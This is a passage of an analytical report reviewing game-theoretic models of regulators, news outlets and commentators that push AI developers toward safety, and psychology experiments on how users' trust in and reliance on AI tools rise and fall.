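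The other remedy, in which users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, works better. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing in a market of safe developers once about 12.5% of users adopt on this condition. If enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding, the regulator doesn't gain by enforcing in such a market even if all users adopt on this condition. Requiring a good reputation can then leave users worse off, because they turn down products that would have benefited them even if unsafe.

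All of this assumes that everyone knows each regulator's reputation at no cost before deciding. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could supply this information, and propose adding them to the model as another population.

### Accurate news at a price

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator from the model and examines whether news coverage alone could get companies to develop AI safely. It starts from cases in which companies changed course after bad press, as Google did when its AI search feature suggested putting glue on pizza.

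In their game, a user meets a developer and decides whether to adopt its product. The user can adopt blindly, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of news outlet. One investigates developers and identifies them correctly, say, 90% of the time, but following it costs the user something, such as a subscription. The other is free but does not investigate, so its verdicts are no better than coin flips. The outlets themselves never change.

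In one of the paper's examples, a developer gains 0.4 from each adoption and loses 0.2 by making its product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and loses 0.05 by following the accurate outlet. The table and thresholds below were calculated for this report from these values and the paper's formulas.

| User strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
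|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Adopts blindly | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Follows the free outlet | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Follows the accurate outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

When a product is safe, a follower of the accurate outlet adopts it 90% of the time and gains 0.36 on average, minus the 0.05 she pays. When a product is unsafe, she adopts it by mistake 10% of the time and loses 0.08 on average, plus the 0.05 she pays.

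The free outlet is never worth following. It always gives users half the payoff of blind adoption, so they do better to adopt everything when that payoff is positive and nothing when it is negative. In the simulations, the outlet's followers soon disappear. This result depends on the assumption that free news is worthless, which is not true of a good public broadcaster.

### How large the audience must be

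Only followers of the accurate outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently. A developer gains 0.36 from each of them if it is safe and 0.04 if it is not, before paying for safety. Safety costs 0.2, so it pays only if

share of users following the accurate outlet × (0.36 − 0.04) > 0.2

The share must exceed 62.5% whether the other users adopt blindly, stay away, or follow the free outlet, since none of them rewards safety.

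The figure is far above the 11% of users who had to check in the earlier model, mostly because this model assumes that safety costs the developer half its revenue rather than an eighth. If safety cost an eighth here too, about 16% of users would have to follow the accurate outlet, close to the 14% who had to check in the earlier model when there was no penalty. Journalists may therefore protect users about as well as users' own checks do, but neither can easily make a developer spend half its revenue on safety.

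The audience an outlet needs also depends on its accuracy. At 80% accuracy, 83% of users must follow the outlet. At 75% or below, no audience is large enough, because the outlet misjudges too many developers, both safe and unsafe. If safety costs only 0.1, the minimum accuracy falls to 62.5%.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues varied these quantities in simulations. They report that users and developers can sustain cooperation, their term for adoption and safe development, if following the accurate outlet costs at most about 0.35 and safety costs at most about 0.25. The outlet has to be more accurate as either cost rises.

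The paper's limit of 0.35 on the cost of news is probably too high, given the payoffs. The accurate outlet is most useful when two-thirds of developers are safe, because adopting blindly and not adopting then both have an average payoff of zero. At that point, its verdicts are worth only about 0.21 to a user in the example. If the outlet costs more than that, a user always does better by ignoring it. With 90% accuracy and a user benefit of 0.4, the verdicts could never be worth more than 0.32, however harmful unsafe products were.

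### Success drives the audience away

In the example, a user does best by following the accurate outlet when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below 30% she does best by avoiding AI, and above 88% by adopting it blindly. If every developer is safe, a follower earns 0.09 less than a blind adopter, 0.05 because of the price and 0.04 because of false warnings about safe products.

This leads to the same kind of cycle as users' own checks, with 62.5% as the turning point for developers. The audience leaves when products are safe and returns when they are unsafe, and in the paper's simulations the cycle continues indefinitely.

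Subsidizing the accurate outlet would not end the cycle. Even if it were free, its false warnings would lead users to drop it once about 95% of developers were safe. But a subsidy would bring users back sooner, when fewer developers had become unsafe.

The market can also collapse into unsafe products that nobody adopts, and this state is stable here too. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the example twice, each time with users divided equally among the four strategies. Only a quarter of users therefore followed the accurate outlet at first, and developers began by abandoning safety. The market cycled when half of the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when 45% were. The result depended on whether the accurate outlet's audience grew past 62.5% of users before safe developers became too rare for the news to be worth its price.

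The paper tests how common collapse is by running the model from 1,172,286 starting points, with both the price of accurate news and the cost of safety set at 0.1. Collapse occurred in 38.6% of the runs. The paper counts every starting point equally, but real markets do not start at random, so this figure is not the probability that a real market would collapse. The paper also prints the replicator equation with an extra factor, one minus the strategy's own share. This factor leaves the thresholds unchanged but slows change in common strategies more than in rare ones, so the standard equation could give a different percentage.

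Across all starting points, the average cooperation rate was 0.54. This measure averages the share of developers who are safe with the rate at which users adopt AI, whether or not it is safe. A rate of 0.54 therefore need not indicate moderate success, since a market in which everyone blindly adopted unsafe AI would score 0.5.

Smaller simulated populations, with 100 users and 50 developers, consistently recover even when they start with only unsafe developers and users who never adopt. As in the earlier simulations of finite populations, copying depends only loosely on payoffs, so safe developers can become common by luck. Companies that respond more sharply to losses would be less likely to recover this way.

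### Whether journalists will investigate

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) treats journalists and other public commentators as self-interested players. A commentator can either guess or pay for an investigation, which always produces a correct verdict. It gains reputation when it is right and loses reputation when it is wrong, but only if users follow it. Users either follow commentators or never adopt AI. Accurate commentators investigate no matter what happens to their audience.

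A guess is sometimes right, so an investigation improves a commentator's reputation only when a guess would have been wrong. Investigating therefore pays if

*y* × *p* × (*g* + *l*) > *k*

where *y* is the share of users who follow commentators, *p* is the chance that an uninvestigated verdict is wrong, *g* is the reputational gain from a correct verdict, *l* is the loss from a wrong one, and *k* is the cost of investigating. In one passage the paper describes *p* as the chance that a guess is right, but its payoff table treats it as the chance that a guess is wrong, as here. The numerical examples set it at 0.5, where the two readings coincide.

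If an investigation costs 0.5 and the reputational gain and loss are both 1, commentators investigate only when more than half of users follow them. If the gain rises to 5, about 17% is enough. If an investigation costs 5, commentators don't investigate even when all users follow them, unless the gain and loss add up to more than 10. In the simulations, commentators with little reputation to gain or lose stop reporting accurately, and more developers become unsafe.

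Commentators may not investigate even when the benefit to their audience would exceed the cost. Suppose 40% of users follow them and all developers are safe. In the paper's examples, a safe product is worth 4 to a user. A commentator who guesses steers followers away from half of the safe products, so investigating would raise each follower's average payoff from 2 to 4. Averaged over all users, that is a gain of 0.8, which exceeds the investigation cost of 0.5. But with a reputational gain and loss of 1 each, the commentator would gain only 0.4 from investigating, which is less than the cost, and so does not investigate.

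The problem is probably worse than in Balabanova and colleagues' model, because the model fixes the chance that a guess is wrong. In a real market, a commentator who declares every product safe without looking is wrong only as often as products are unsafe. With a reputational gain of 5, a loss of 1 and an investigation cost of 0.5, guessing beats investigation once more than about 92% of developers are safe, even if every user is following. Commentators would then stop investigating for much the same reason that users stop checking. The model also cannot show readers ceasing to follow commentators in a safe market, because it has no blind adopters.

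Reputation also rewards accuracy only if the truth comes out. In the model it always does, but in practice readers may never learn whether a developer skipped a safety test. In the example with a gain of 5, the share of users who must follow commentators would rise from 17% to 83% if the truth came out in only one case in five. Newsrooms therefore have a reason to cover a scandal that will soon end up in court rather than an AI company's hidden test records.

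The cost of an investigation is also largely fixed, but in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, each follower pays the same price however many there are. Suppose instead that the followers split a fixed bill, which comes to 0.05 each when 62.5% of users follow the outlet. If the audience shrinks to 25%, each follower pays 0.125, and following the outlet beats blind adoption only when fewer than about 78% of developers are safe, instead of 88%. Below an audience of about 15%, the news costs each follower more than it can be worth, so the outlet cannot win readers back by being useful. An outlet's audience could fall that low for reasons unrelated to AI, and if the outlet closed, its investigations of developers would end.

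Free copying makes it harder to cover the cost of reporting, because once one outlet publishes a finding, others can repeat it without paying for the work. Repetition does put more pressure on the developer. If each paying follower told one other user, who acted on the news, about 31% of users would have to pay for the news to create the same pressure, instead of 62.5%. But users who can hear the news from another user have less reason to pay for it.

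### Reporting on developers or on regulators

Balabanova and colleagues compare commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. The payoffs give these conditions for a lasting market with safe products and wide adoption:

| | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Followers adopt if | The product is safe | The regulator enforces the rules |
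| Developers stay safe because | Unsafe products find no users | The fine exceeds the cost of safety |
| Regulators | Do not enforce | Enforce |
| Conditions, besides investigation being worthwhile | Safety costs less than the revenue from adoption | Safety costs less than the fine, and enforcement costs less than the regulator's funding |

Reporting on developers works more directly. In the paper's examples, safety lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 and adoption raises it by 4, so a developer that would otherwise lose its users chooses safety even without a regulator. Regulators then have nothing to do and save their money.

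Reporting on regulators supplies the public reputation that Alalawi and colleagues assumed. It sustains legal enforcement, but only if regulators can afford to enforce. Their funding in the examples is 4, so this market lasts when enforcement costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5. Even when a regulator does its job, followers may adopt an unsafe product, because they know that the regulator punishes unsafe developers but don't know whether this particular developer is safe.

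This comparison favours reporting on developers partly because both kinds of investigation cost the same in the model. One regulator may oversee dozens of companies, so users could learn something about all of them from a single report on it. A regulator may also be able to demand records that a journalist can't get. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that if investigation costs matter this much, developers and regulators should be more transparent as institutions, in addition to making their AI systems more transparent. That conclusion applies whether it is better to report on developers or on regulators.

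They also had language models play the four roles in early 2025, using GPT-4o from OpenAI and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. Newer models have since replaced both. Each game lasted one round, the players could not communicate, and the prompt listed every combination of choices with its payoffs. In the commentator's role, both models tended to investigate when the reputational gain was large, as the theory predicts. In the regulator's role, they nearly always declined to enforce, which fits the theory when commentators investigate developers but not when commentators investigate regulators. The models also chose unsafe development more often than the theory predicts when commentators investigated regulators. These results show how two language models responded to a list of payoffs and provide very little evidence about how editors spend their budgets.

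### What the models leave out

Neither model of journalists includes biased outlets. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose representing bias as an outlet's default opinion, which it keeps unless its investigation uncovers the truth. To apply this to the example, suppose three outlets each uncover the truth 80% of the time. When they fail, one flips a coin, one calls the developer safe, and one calls it unsafe. The outlet that flips a coin is right 90% of the time, the same as the accurate outlet in the example.

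All three outlets put the same pressure on developers, because each is 80 percentage points more likely to give a good verdict to a safe developer than to an unsafe one. Bias of this kind changes which outlet users prefer. When more than two-thirds of developers are safe, the enthusiastic outlet serves its followers best because it gives no false warnings, although it clears a fifth of unsafe products. The hostile outlet is more useful when most products are unsafe. If an outlet ignored what its own investigations found, its verdicts would no longer reward safety.

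Users in these models also follow only one source, while real users hear from many. Two independent outlets that are each right 90% of the time would disagree about 18% of developers, and when they agreed, they would be right almost 99% of the time. But if one outlet only repeats the other, their agreement adds no information. Readers often can't tell whether five stories come from five investigations or from one.

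Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also leave out harm to people who are not users, such as writers whose work an AI system plagiarises or members of a minority whom it treats unfairly. News about such harm has the same problem as users' own checks. If the invoice tool delays payments to small suppliers, the firm using it may even benefit from keeping its cash longer, so an accurate story about the delays would give it no reason to stop using the tool.

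## Experiments on how trust changes after successes and failures

Real users have to judge whether a product is safe from a run of good and bad outputs, whereas users in the game-theory models find out as soon as they check. If the invoice tool gets ten payments right and the eleventh wrong, the bookkeeper has to decide how much less to rely on it. Psychologists can test whether people in her position adjust their reliance by roughly the right amount.

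In the usual experiment, a participant does a series of short tasks with an AI system whose accuracy the researchers have fixed in advance, often by scripting its answers. On each task she decides whether to use the system's answer, and then learns whether it was right. Some researchers then ask how much she trusts the system, which measures an attitude. Others ask her to estimate the chance that its next answer will be right. Still others record what she does, such as handing over the next task or betting on an answer, and only this method measures reliance.

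### A Bayesian learner

To judge whether people update as the evidence warrants, researchers compare them with an imaginary learner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief after new evidence. The learner starts with a prior, an initial estimate *p* of the system's accuracy. A number *S* describes how firmly she holds it, counted in answers she might already have seen. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, her estimate is

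(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

An invented user starts with an estimate of 70%, which she holds as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. The last column shows someone who changes their estimate by only half as much as the Bayesian learner each time.

| Evidence so far | Bayesian learner | Half-speed learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One success | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Ten successes | 85% | 77.5% |
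| Ten successes, then one failure | 81% | 75.5% |

The failure lowers the Bayesian learner's estimate by 4 points, whereas an eleventh success would have raised it by only 0.7. She expected a success, so she learns more from a failure. For this learner, a fall is about six times as large as a rise when her estimate is 85%, three times as large at 75%, and the same size at 50%. A user whose trust drops faster than it grows may therefore be reasoning well, but this does not justify every drop. To go from 85% to 60% after one failure, the learner would have to count it as more than eight failures.

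### Why failures weigh more than successes

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a memory test to compare how much trust in an automated aid falls after a wrong recommendation with how much it rises after a correct one. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen. After a first choice, they received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. When the participant's first and final choices were both right or both wrong, the fall was 2.6 to 3.1 times the rise.

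The asymmetry alone is poor evidence of bias, though researchers often cite this kind of result as evidence that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. The Bayesian learner would show a three-to-one ratio at an estimate of about 75%, and average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups. Trust ratings are not probabilities, so the match is only rough.

Two of the paper's other findings are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if it led them to a wrong final answer, but by 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to correct a mistake, and by 1.2 when it agreed with their first choice. Participants seem to have been rating their own results as well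 as the aid.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described a more drastic reaction, which they called algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) summarises the finding as a fall in trust larger than Bayes' rule would justify, which leads people to reject even algorithms that perform better than the alternative. This rejection matters most in practice, because even a justified drop in trust is a bad reason for a person to take over a task from an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

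Errors that a system presents confidently may do longer-lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Each answer came with a confidence score, and participants bet up to 10 cents on their judgement of whether the answer was right. One group saw informative scores throughout. Another saw informative scores for ten questions, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more questions like the first ten. The second group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

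In a further comparison, participants who had seen five confident errors were still betting less after the fortieth question than those who had seen none (5.3 cents against 6.8), though by then they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well, with 90% of their judgements correct against 92%. A single confident error, unlike the run of five, lowered bets by only about half a cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

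### Sliders that do not move

The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues directly tested the comparison with Bayes' rule. They had 240 American adults use one simulated assistant for three kinds of task, with ten trials of each. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then used a slider to estimate the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

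Before each task, participants also said how far one correct or one wrong answer would shift their estimate. The researchers used these replies to calculate *S* for each person, so that they would not mistake a firmly held prior for a failure to learn. On average, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian learner. In the table above, the half-speed learner's estimate drops less than the Bayesian learner's after the failure but still ends up lower, because it rose too little after the ten successes.

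Few participants may have learned in this way. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that the participant's estimate did not change on 67.3% of them. Among the estimates that did change, the response to evidence was about 95% of the Bayesian step, compared with 49% overall. The overall figure therefore combines many unchanged estimates with fewer that moved about as far as they should have. The 95% figure is biased upward, because selecting the estimates that changed also selects the larger reactions, and the researchers treat it only as descriptive.

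The odds that a participant would change her estimate were almost four times as high when the outcome was the complete opposite of what she expected as when it was exactly what she expected. Participants changed their estimates after about 37% of the first three trials, compared with about 30% of later ones. Confidence, knowledge of AI and general trust in automation did not reliably predict which participants would keep the same estimate throughout a task.

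A participant who leaves the slider at 70 may have learned nothing, learned a little but rounded her answer back to 70, or grown tired of adjusting it. Biswas and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations from their data. Rounding probably does not fully explain the unchanged ratings, however. Participants who never moved the slider in all 30 trials saw outcomes as surprising as the others did, but ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. The others reduced their error from about 31 points to 21. A 30-point error is too large to attribute to rounding, so those who never moved the slider either failed to learn or did not bother to report what they had learned.

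In the original experiment, participants' estimates predicted whether they relied on the AI. Each additional ten points in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and each additional ten points of confidence in her own ability went with about 14% lower odds. The reanalysis adds little on this point because the researchers did not model whether participants whose estimates stayed the same also kept delegating. Estimates changed after 30% of the trials on which participants delegated and 33% of the others, but a participant could start doing the work herself without changing her estimate.

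Experience with one task also affected the next. For every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, her estimate at the start of the next was three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. A user who knows nothing else about an assistant can reasonably guess that if it is good at grammar, it is somewhat better than average at planning trips. The risk is that the user keeps relying on this guess when it is no longer useful, as the bookkeeper would by following the tool's advice on dropping a supplier because it had been so good with invoices.

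### Learning without hearing the answer

People who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out whether it was right. Jones and Bergen (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using multi-turn conversations with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Without feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a helpful one. In one of the experiments, participants trusted language-model advisers more than human ones, 83% against 65%, and a helpful track record benefited the models more than the humans. These results are hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion as a general rule. People may turn away from an algorithm only after they see its errors.

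A developer could try to make up for missing feedback by explaining a system's weaknesses at the start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) with 418 members of the British public, who each assessed 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy.

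The five groups of participants differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no examples, one saw predictions with high scores, one saw predictions with low scores, and one saw one of each. The fifth also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

This warning had small and inconsistent effects. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics, such as their tendency to trust technology. The researchers also measured calibration, or how well participants' case-by-case ratings matched the model's performance. The warned group differed in calibration from the group that saw no examples on only three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. What people learned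 beforehand explained about 3% of the variation in calibration. Examples of good and bad predictions made no clear difference to trust.

Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. This is limited evidence against learning from experience, because participants did not know the true diagnoses, so they could learn what the predictions looked like but not which ones were wrong.

The set of 15 cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of predictions, but much of the figure could arise even if nobody noticed any. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, those whose set was 70% correct would look perfectly calibrated and those whose set was 50% correct would look badly calibrated. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation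 in the trust ratings themselves.

Writing offers even less feedback, since a paragraph usually has no correct version. In the *Authorship Drift* (2026) experiment, 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Their trust in the model rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.12. If the pattern in the delegation experiment also holds for writing, both changes would lead people to hand over more of the work. But confidence stayed stable for 57% of participants and declined for 28%, and it fell more slowly among those who trusted the model more. Without a standard for a good paragraph, we can't tell whether the rise in trust was warranted.

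### Credit for an AI that catches mistakes

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, reversed the usual roles by having a human make the mistake and an AI system catch it. Each of 157 participants played a student planning courses with a human adviser in a single simulated session. Some sessions went smoothly, but in others the adviser at first missed an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI tool found it, either at the adviser's request or while monitoring the session automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

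Participants still judged the adviser more harshly after the missed course. Without AI, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 after a mistake and 85 when there was no mistake. When the adviser called on the AI tool, the ratings were 67 and 83. Whether the adviser made a mistake explained about 12% of the variation in these ratings and 15% of the variation in willingness to use the adviser again. On a seven-point scale, a mistake reduced that willingness by 2.0 points without AI, 1.2 with AI on request and 0.6 with automatic monitoring. The drops were smaller with AI, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out that AI modestly softens the effect of a mistake.

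Participants did not rate the AI tool significantly higher when it had caught a mistake than when there had been none to catch. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human in front of them responsible and give the software little credit. The gain may also have been too small to detect. One success moves the Bayesian learner from 70% to 72.7%, a rise of less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the experiment would probably have missed a gain of that size because only 109 participants saw a version with AI. As Kim and colleagues point out, the AI was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show how people would react if it failed.

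### When one failure may mean an update

The Bayesian formula above assumes that the system's accuracy never changes, so an old answer counts as much as a new one, and a single failure after a long good record hardly matters. If the bookkeeper has seen 4 wrong payments in 2,000 and the next one is also wrong, her estimate of the error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. With the figures used earlier, a $20 check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 0.44%, so she should keep clicking "approve".

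Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has just released an update that raises the error rate from 0.2% to 2%. The worse version is ten times as likely to make a wrong payment, so seeing one raises the probability of a bad update from 10% to about 53%. The error rate she should expect rises from 0.38% to 1.15%, and checking becomes worthwhile. The record and the failure are the same as before, but she reaches a different conclusion because she allows for the possibility of a change.

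Her suspicion should also fade slowly. Even if every later payment were correct, she would need to see about 108 before the expected error rate fell low enough that checking was no longer worthwhile. So a sharp fall in trust followed by a slow recovery can be the correct response if the system might have changed, even though it would be an apparent overreaction if the system had stayed the same. The kind of error also matters. The old version might well have misread a smudged amount, but if the tool invents an order number on a clean invoice for the first time in 2,000 payments, a new version is a better explanation.

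The betting game was a case of this sort. The simulated system normally gave the right answer 70% of the time, and its wrong answers came with low confidence scores. At that accuracy, five wrong answers in a row would occur by chance about once in 400 sets of five, even before considering the high confidence scores that came with these errors. Participants who cut their bets had noticed a real change. The system then returned to normal without notice, and their caution cost them money. They gained about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for participants who had never seen the errors. They still had some reason to be cautious, because they had seen the system change once and could expect it to change again.

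This defence justifies a sharp reaction only when the system could plausibly have changed. A user who knows that her software has stayed the same for a year should react less to a failure than one who receives weekly updates. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that the system might change partway through and then showing everyone the same failure. Yang, Dhuliawala, Biswas and their respective colleagues did not run this test.

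It is hard to tell from existing experiments whether people gradually give less weight to older evidence, as they should when a system may have changed. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues fitted several models to each participant's estimates, including one that discounts older evidence in this way. To test this method, they simulated participants who followed that model and tried to identify them from ten trials, but succeeded only 4% of the time.

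### Rare errors and free answers

Laboratory systems fail far more often than a good commercial tool does. In the two experiments that tracked trust or beliefs after every trial, the assistants were wrong between 10% and 70% of the time. With an error rate of 0.2%, 98% of ten-trial sessions would contain no failure. Researchers need frequent errors to study reactions to them, but their participants soon learn that errors are normal. A user who first sees an error after months of reliable service may react quite differently.

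Sessions are also short. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average, and the memory experiment about half an hour. Participants in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own mistakes, used the chatbot only once, and the paper leaves open whether corrections still preserve a chatbot's credibility after repeated errors. The stakes are low too. A wrong judgement in the betting game cost a participant at most 10 cents, while a wrong payment costs the bookkeeper's firm $5,000. Higher stakes might make people pay closer attention to the evidence, or make one bad experience harder to forget.

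People's reports can also differ from their actions, which is why Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets instead of ratings. Participants in the skin-lesion study only gave ratings and never had to act on a prediction. Those in the advising study said whether they would use the adviser again but did not get the chance to.

Participants who received feedback didn't have to check the answers themselves, because the researchers told them after every trial whether the answer was right. These experiments therefore measure how people use evidence they already have. The bookkeeper gets the same information only by checking an invoice herself, and after a long run of correct payments she may no longer think checking is worth the effort.

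## Experiments on why people stop checking and what restores it

Psychologists used flight simulators to study this loss of interest in checking long before AI tools read invoices. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

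After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. The constancy itself seems to have dulled their attention. If they had simply been saving effort where failures were rare, those with a consistently unreliable routine should have stayed alert, but they were also in the constant group.

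When watching the systems was people's only task, the decline disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could recognize failures but had stopped looking for them when they had other work to do, as a bookkeeper does on most days. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey also tied complacency to competing demands on attention. They reported that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

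Their review treats complacency together with automation bias, in which people let an automated aid replace their own search for information. This bias leads to two kinds of error. The bookkeeper makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong amount that the invoice tool proposed, and an error of omission if she misses a duplicate invoice because the tool didn't flag it.

### Why rare faults slip through

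Rare faults are hard to catch partly because warning signs are less reliable when faults are rare. Suppose a slightly odd supplier name appears on 80% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. If a fifth of all payments are wrong, a payment with an odd name has an 80% chance of being wrong. If only 0.2% are wrong, that chance falls to about 3%. A bookkeeper who follows up a few odd names and finds nothing learns to ignore them.

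She would be wrong to ignore them. A 3% chance of losing $5,000 still justifies a $20 check, which would save about $140 on average. But she would struggle to learn this from experience, because about 97 of every 100 odd names turn out to be harmless.

Boredom also makes each check less useful. If a check catches 40% of errors instead of 90%, the error rate at which a $20 check breaks even rises from 0.44% to 1%. A firm can then pay for many checks that are hardly worth making, while its records show that somebody looked at every invoice.

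### Recruiters with a better AI

A better tool could make this worse by giving people less reason to pay attention. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI.

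Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They first judged 4 applicants alone and 8 with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback. Their bonus, up to $20, depended on their accuracy.

As Dell'Acqua expected, recruiters followed the 85% AI more often than the 75% one. Those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than any other group and opened more of the applicant's details. They also did better than those with the 85% AI on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They made more correct decisions too, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

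In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) reads the study's results as showing that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so recruiters lowered its accuracy by overruling it. Collins says that, if anything, they relied on it too little.

He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. The instructions differed in wording as well as in percentages. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some", so the wording may have mattered more than the numbers.

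The theory behind the experiment holds under its assumptions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter sees a signal from the AI and can either follow it or spend effort *C* to learn the right answer for certain. A right decision is worth 1, so she makes the effort only when the chance that following the signal would be a mistake is greater than *C*.

Take *C* = 0.1 and suppose half the applicants are good enough. The model's formulas then give these results:

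| AI's own accuracy | Share of applicants the recruiter examines | Combined accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.944 |

The better AI makes the decisions slightly less accurate, but it halves the recruiter's work and leaves her better off. At *C* = 0.2 the better AI also makes the decisions more accurate, so even in the model a worse AI does not always lead to better decisions.

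In the model, effort always leads to the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so spending an extra minute on an application could easily lead them to reject good advice. More experienced recruiters gained most from the AI that was 75% accurate, but they did worse than inexperienced ones with the AI that was always right, apparently because they were more willing to overrule it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people try less when their tool is better, but weak evidence that firms should buy a worse one.

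### Accepting wrong answers from language models

Recruiters could look at the application themselves, but people who ask a language model a question often have no other source to look at, and the model nearly always answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated one. The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

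In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The last three experiments put money at stake for some participants. In Study 2, the first of the three, those participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table gives the results of Studies 2 and 3.

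| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Access to AI made people less accurate and much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence without money at stake rose from about 30 to 76. With money at stake, people who had AI lost an average of more than 6 cents a question, although they could have declined every question at no cost. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and people declined to answer only 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it.

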